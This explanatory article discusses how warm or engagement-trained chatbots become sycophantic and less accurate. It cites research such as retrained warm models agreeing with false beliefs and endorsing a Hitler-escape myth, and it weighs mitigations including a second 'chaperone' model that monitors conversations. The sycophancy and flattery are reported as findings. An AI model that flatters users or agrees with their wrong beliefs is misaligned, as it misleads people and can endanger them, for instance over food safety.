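Meta's more recent paper is more cautious about user feedback than its first. Nie and colleagues conclude that models trained to predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. One reason is that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so training on the predictions can reproduce the sycophancy that OpenAI reported. Another is that people rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. If a chatbot asked the host whether her guest had to avoid gluten completely, any thumbs-up would go to the next answer.

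The team had a failure of its own with the twelfth version of its model. That version won 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model based on user traffic, but the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9% and the model's use of emojis jumped. After that, the team used predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations only to help select training examples, and tried to keep the win rate below 65%.

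This protects Meta from a reward model that mispredicts what users enjoy, but the goal is still engagement, so users can still get a model they enjoy that gives wrong answers. Between the model's first and fifteenth versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The seventh version scored 79.5% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.6% for a standard Llama model of the same size. Ratings from the public can't have caused the lower score, because that version came before the public launch. Training for conversation may reduce accuracy somewhat, whatever the tone.

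Anthropic's researchers write that human feedback still plays "a central role" after the first stage of training, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written principles. They warn that most preference data captures what people want in the short term. The Associated Press (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date". This compares them with earlier models but doesn't show how much weight users' ratings carry.

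OpenAI's detailed explanations date from spring 2025, and its methods may have changed since. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help when someone never discovers that a belief is false, or when a user's satisfaction comes from a lasting bond with the chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about Cheng and colleagues' results and that Google declined to comment on Gemini.

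A developer can find out whether fondness is distorting its feedback by checking a random sample of answers from each model, including answers that nobody rated. In the invented example, a check of 1,000 conversations would find 100 errors by the neutral model and 150 by the warm one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing the complaints by the errors would show that users reported 8% of the neutral model's errors but only 4.5% of the warm model's. The developer would then know that fewer complaints about the warm model did not mean it was more accurate.

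## Can a chatbot be friendly and still invite correction?

If a developer audits its models and finds that the friendly one makes more mistakes than the neutral one, it could drop the friendliness, or keep it and look for other ways to prevent errors and get users to point them out. The choice depends partly on whether friendliness itself causes mistakes, which researchers at Oxford have tested.

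### Five models retrained to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and four models with downloadable weights to write more warmly. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer that the model means well.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 answers with more empathy, validation and informal language. They told it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten answers. They measured the models' warmth with a formula that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

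Both versions of each model then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. After adjusting for model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points.

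(The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats. None of the four task averages reaches 10, so the range presumably describes particular models or conditions, and 7.43 is the better summary.)

In an example from the University of Oxford, two models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm counterpart invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many believe he did escape.

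The researchers also added sentences to the questions, in which the user mentioned a mood, a feeling about the model or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
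| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for a question alone was 6.8.)

In these tests, telling the model that the user felt close to it did not significantly change the gap, but a user's low mood did make the warm models' answers worse. A host who mentions a miserable week before asking whether couscous is gluten-free would therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer, especially if she says she thinks it is.

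Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. The warm answers were shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

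So retraining alone doesn't explain the extra errors. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, and they compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals. If the rewriting sometimes dropped a caveat, the models could have learned to drop caveats too.

### More errors, and more people believing them

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the models made more errors, while in Yazan and colleagues' experiment the users agreed more. A warm chatbot could have both effects.

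Suppose a neutral model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its warm version gets 27.4 wrong. With the rates of agreement from Yazan and colleagues' model, users would accept:

- **Neutral chatbot:** 20 × 35% = 7 wrong answers.
- **Warm chatbot:** 27.4 × 53% ≈ 14.5 wrong answers.

The extra errors alone would raise the figure from 7 to 9.6, the extra agreement alone would raise it to 10.6, and the two together would double it. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they combine different questions and models and because the estimate for agreement is very imprecise. But the two effects multiply, so a developer who measures only one will underestimate the harm.

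### Why warm answers need not be wrong

The training material shows that an answer can be both warm and accurate. GPT-4o produced thousands of friendly rewrites that were meant to keep the facts, and Yazan and colleagues' warm answers did the same. Problems arose when models trained on such answers had to write new ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write kindly, so a model that learns to be kind may also learn to soften the truth.

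Nothing in the five models' training rewarded accuracy, whereas commercial developers usually train for several goals at once. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of retraining them, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though one model's performance still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The five models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

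An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). This is an assertion rather than a test result, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. They call it an open question whether either would work.

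A developer could also have one model write the answer and a second adjust its tone, as the researchers did to make their training material. This requires a second round of computing for every answer, and someone would have to check that the second model doesn't change "couscous contains wheat" to "you may want to double-check the couscous".

### A less effusive default

The easiest change is to make the chatbot less effusive. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's notices. The update covered people on the Free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

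The cold-trained models suggest that a plainer tone need not reduce accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that it might make people less likely to agree with errors. But tone is only part of the problem, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rewarded agreement more than warmth. A chatbot could stop calling the host thoughtful and still tell her that couscous is fine because she said she thought so.

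The cost falls on users who valued the old manner, as the GPT-4o protesters did.

### Warmth for emotional conversations only

A chatbot could use a plain tone for recipes and a warm one for grief. This fits what people want from each kind of conversation, but people mix the two. Reserving warmth for sad users would also be risky, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost the most accuracy with those users.

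A safer reply would offer a kind sentence about the bad week, then state flatly that couscous is made from wheat. In rules published in October 2025 and since replaced, OpenAI (2025) similarly asked ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings in conversations about mental health but avoid "unrealistic reassurances".

A chatbot that changes its manner mid-conversation may also put people off. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept one style or adapted to theirs turn by turn. People were less satisfied with the adaptive version and even thought it was less adaptive. Brandt and Wang attribute this to the shifts making it seem incoherent. Their chatbot matched its style to the user's rather than to the topic, so the finding applies here only by inference.

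### Visible self-correction

Judging by Sen and Lee's experiment with Drew, a chatbot that announces and corrects its own mistake can fix the user's belief without losing much trust. Self-correction also shows users that pointing out errors is normal in the conversation, which might make it easier for them to do so.

A chatbot that corrects itself can fix only the errors it detects, but users may come to rely on it to catch them all. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot correct itself once with some users but not others, then planting a second error to see whether the first group notices it less often.

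### Asking to be checked

Kelley and colleagues' respondents preferred invitations to warnings, and an invitation also suits a friendly persona better. It probably works best when it names something specific to check. "Check that the packet doesn't list wheat" does this for the host, unlike "Let me know if anything looks wrong", and reading the packet might revive her faint memory.

No experiment has tested whether a warm chatbot's requests to be checked make people check its answers more. These requests require effort from the user, and if one follows every answer, people will learn to skip it. They could even backfire if they make the chatbot seem so honest that people don't bother checking.

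### Stating doubt

The evidence is better for having the chatbot say when it is unsure. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, people agreed less with answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", and their own answers were more accurate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in OpenAI's current rules includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An August revision had already clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This clarification matters for a host whose question assumes that couscous is safe.

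Expressing doubt is useful only if the chatbot does it selectively. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If it expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 7 of the wrong ones, a user who checks those 20 will catch 7 errors. If it expresses doubt about 80 answers, including 9 of the wrong ones, she must check four times as many to catch two more errors. However selective the chatbot is, it will give some wrong answers without expressing doubt, and she may assume those are correct.

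### Reporting in one step, outside the persona

In Goeken and colleagues' research, ratings were inflated when chatbots collected them, which is a reason not to let a friendly persona collect complaints about itself. The thumbs-down button is already separate from the persona, but it doesn't distinguish a false statement from a dull one.

A friendly chatbot could invite correction with a button labelled "This is factually wrong" beside each answer. A host who discovers an error when she cooks her rice could press it without writing a message to a chatbot that has just wished her a lovely evening. Because users are sometimes wrong too, the developer could send the answer to a fact-checker before using the user's report in training. The results with FeedbackGPT support the idea, but a button wouldn't help with errors that people don't notice.

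### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring reminders. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users clearly that it is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation to take a break and remember that the chatbot isn't human.

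These rules can correct a user's false belief about what they are talking to, which matters for children and for anyone who has been deceived. They are poorly suited to getting users to challenge errors, because devoted users tend to know already that they are talking to a machine, and few conversations last long enough to trigger a three-hour timer.

Reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings might encourage people to speak up if they have noticed an error and are holding back to avoid hurting it, but there is little evidence that many users hold back for this reason. A notice that said "This answer has not been checked" would be closer to what users need to know.

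### A second model that watches

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested an AI chaperone, a second model that checks during a conversation whether it has become parasocial. They had Claude write 30 imaginary conversations of 20 messages each. Ten developed a parasocial relationship, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no parasocial relationship, and ten had neither.

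After every message, another copy of Claude judged the whole conversation five times. The researchers tried three rules for when to block it.

| Rule | Parasocial chats blocked (of 10) | Sycophantic chats blocked (of 10) | Ordinary chats blocked (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five votes agree | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A majority | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Any single vote | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The strictest rule was perfect and usually needed no more than three messages. It identified one conversation from the user's opening line, in which she said the chatbot was now the only source she trusted.

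But real attachments develop over months and are much less tidy than conversations written to illustrate a category. The same company's model also wrote the examples and judged them. The test produced no false alarms in 20 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Even at 1%, most flags would be wrong, because strong attachment is rare. According to Axios, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, or 150 in every 100,000, send messages in a given week that may indicate heightened emotional attachment. If a chaperone found all 150 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,150 people, only about one in eight of them correctly.

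The method also used about ten times as much text processing as an ordinary chatbot, and it requires a second system to read people's most private conversations. Rath and colleagues hope that smaller models could do the job with less computing power. They considered blocking or rephrasing replies only in principle and didn't test how users would react.

A chaperone is poorly suited to catching unchallenged errors because it looks for parasocial cues. The couscous answer is friendly and brief but not parasocial, so a chaperone working as intended would let it through. The sycophantic conversations that the looser rules misclassified are closer to what a developer should want to catch. A second model that checked facts would be more useful to the host than one that monitored her feelings.

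### The case for keeping the warmth

Many people find comfort in talking to a chatbot, probably in part because it is warm. Warmth may also make people more willing to ask questions and mention important details. For example, a chatbot can't warn about gluten if the host never mentions her guest's illness. There is little evidence that warmth has this effect, though Oleksa's participants talked longer with the caring chatbot.

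If a chatbot's warmth makes people more willing to ask it questions, it could leave them better informed than a colder, more accurate one. Suppose the host would guess wrong on 40% of such questions on her own. A friendly chatbot that gets 27% wrong would help her more than a colder one that gets 20% wrong but that she never uses. People who would ask either way, such as most office workers with a deadline, would get more wrong answers from the friendly chatbot without this benefit.

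People also have a claim to choose the kind of chatbot they talk to. ChatGPT's users can pick a base tone and adjust its warmth and use of emojis, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Offering this choice is a good answer to the complaint that developers impose a personality on everyone. But if the settings work like the instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, users who choose a warmer tone may unknowingly get more errors. Developers could address this by testing each setting for accuracy and publishing the results.

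The other difficulty is that customizing a chatbot can strengthen the user's bond with it. In Brandt and Wang's experiment, people who created their own avatar for the chatbot felt more rapport with it. The effect was small, and the study didn't examine whether people corrected the chatbot's errors. But people may be less inclined to find fault with a chatbot they designed, as they often are with other things they have made.

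### What the companies want from their chatbots

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a version with a warm and empathetic default style. The current version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, drops most of the detailed guidance on style. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German report on the changes, the model's manner should instead depend more on what users prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the loss of terms such as "kindness" and "love humanity", which he thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat as matters of style.

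The new Spec is firmer on disagreement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In Mowshowitz's reading, the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake and then let them decide. OpenAI is thus letting users set the model's manner while trying to keep the content independent of what they would like to hear. That division is sensible, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that training may not preserve it.

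OpenAI has also tried to describe warmth that doesn't encourage dependence. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company, describes the aim as a default personality that is warm without seeking emotional bonds or implying an inner life. The October 2025 Spec illustrated the difference with a lonely user. A good reply offers to talk about whatever is on her mind, and a bad one tells her that talking to her makes the chatbot happy. Neither example involves a factual mistake, so the advice protects users from one kind of attachment but doesn't make them more willing to object.

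Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. It asks Claude to care about the people it talks to without flattering them or encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it wants the person to have other sources of support. When it disagrees with someone, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should not tell even the white lies that ordinary manners allow.

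Replika has long advertised itself on its home page as "the AI companion who cares", always on the user's side. A user could easily take that as a promise of agreement. Character.AI, by contrast, tells users in a chat notice to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on it as fact or advice. The notice is blunt, but users still have to do the checking, and they may have come to trust the character for other reasons.

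These documents describe intentions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, points out that OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 even though its Model Spec at the time discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Outsiders can check part of this by telling each company's chatbot about a bad week, stating a false belief, and counting how often the chatbot corrects the belief. They would need an experiment with people to learn whether users would correct the chatbot.
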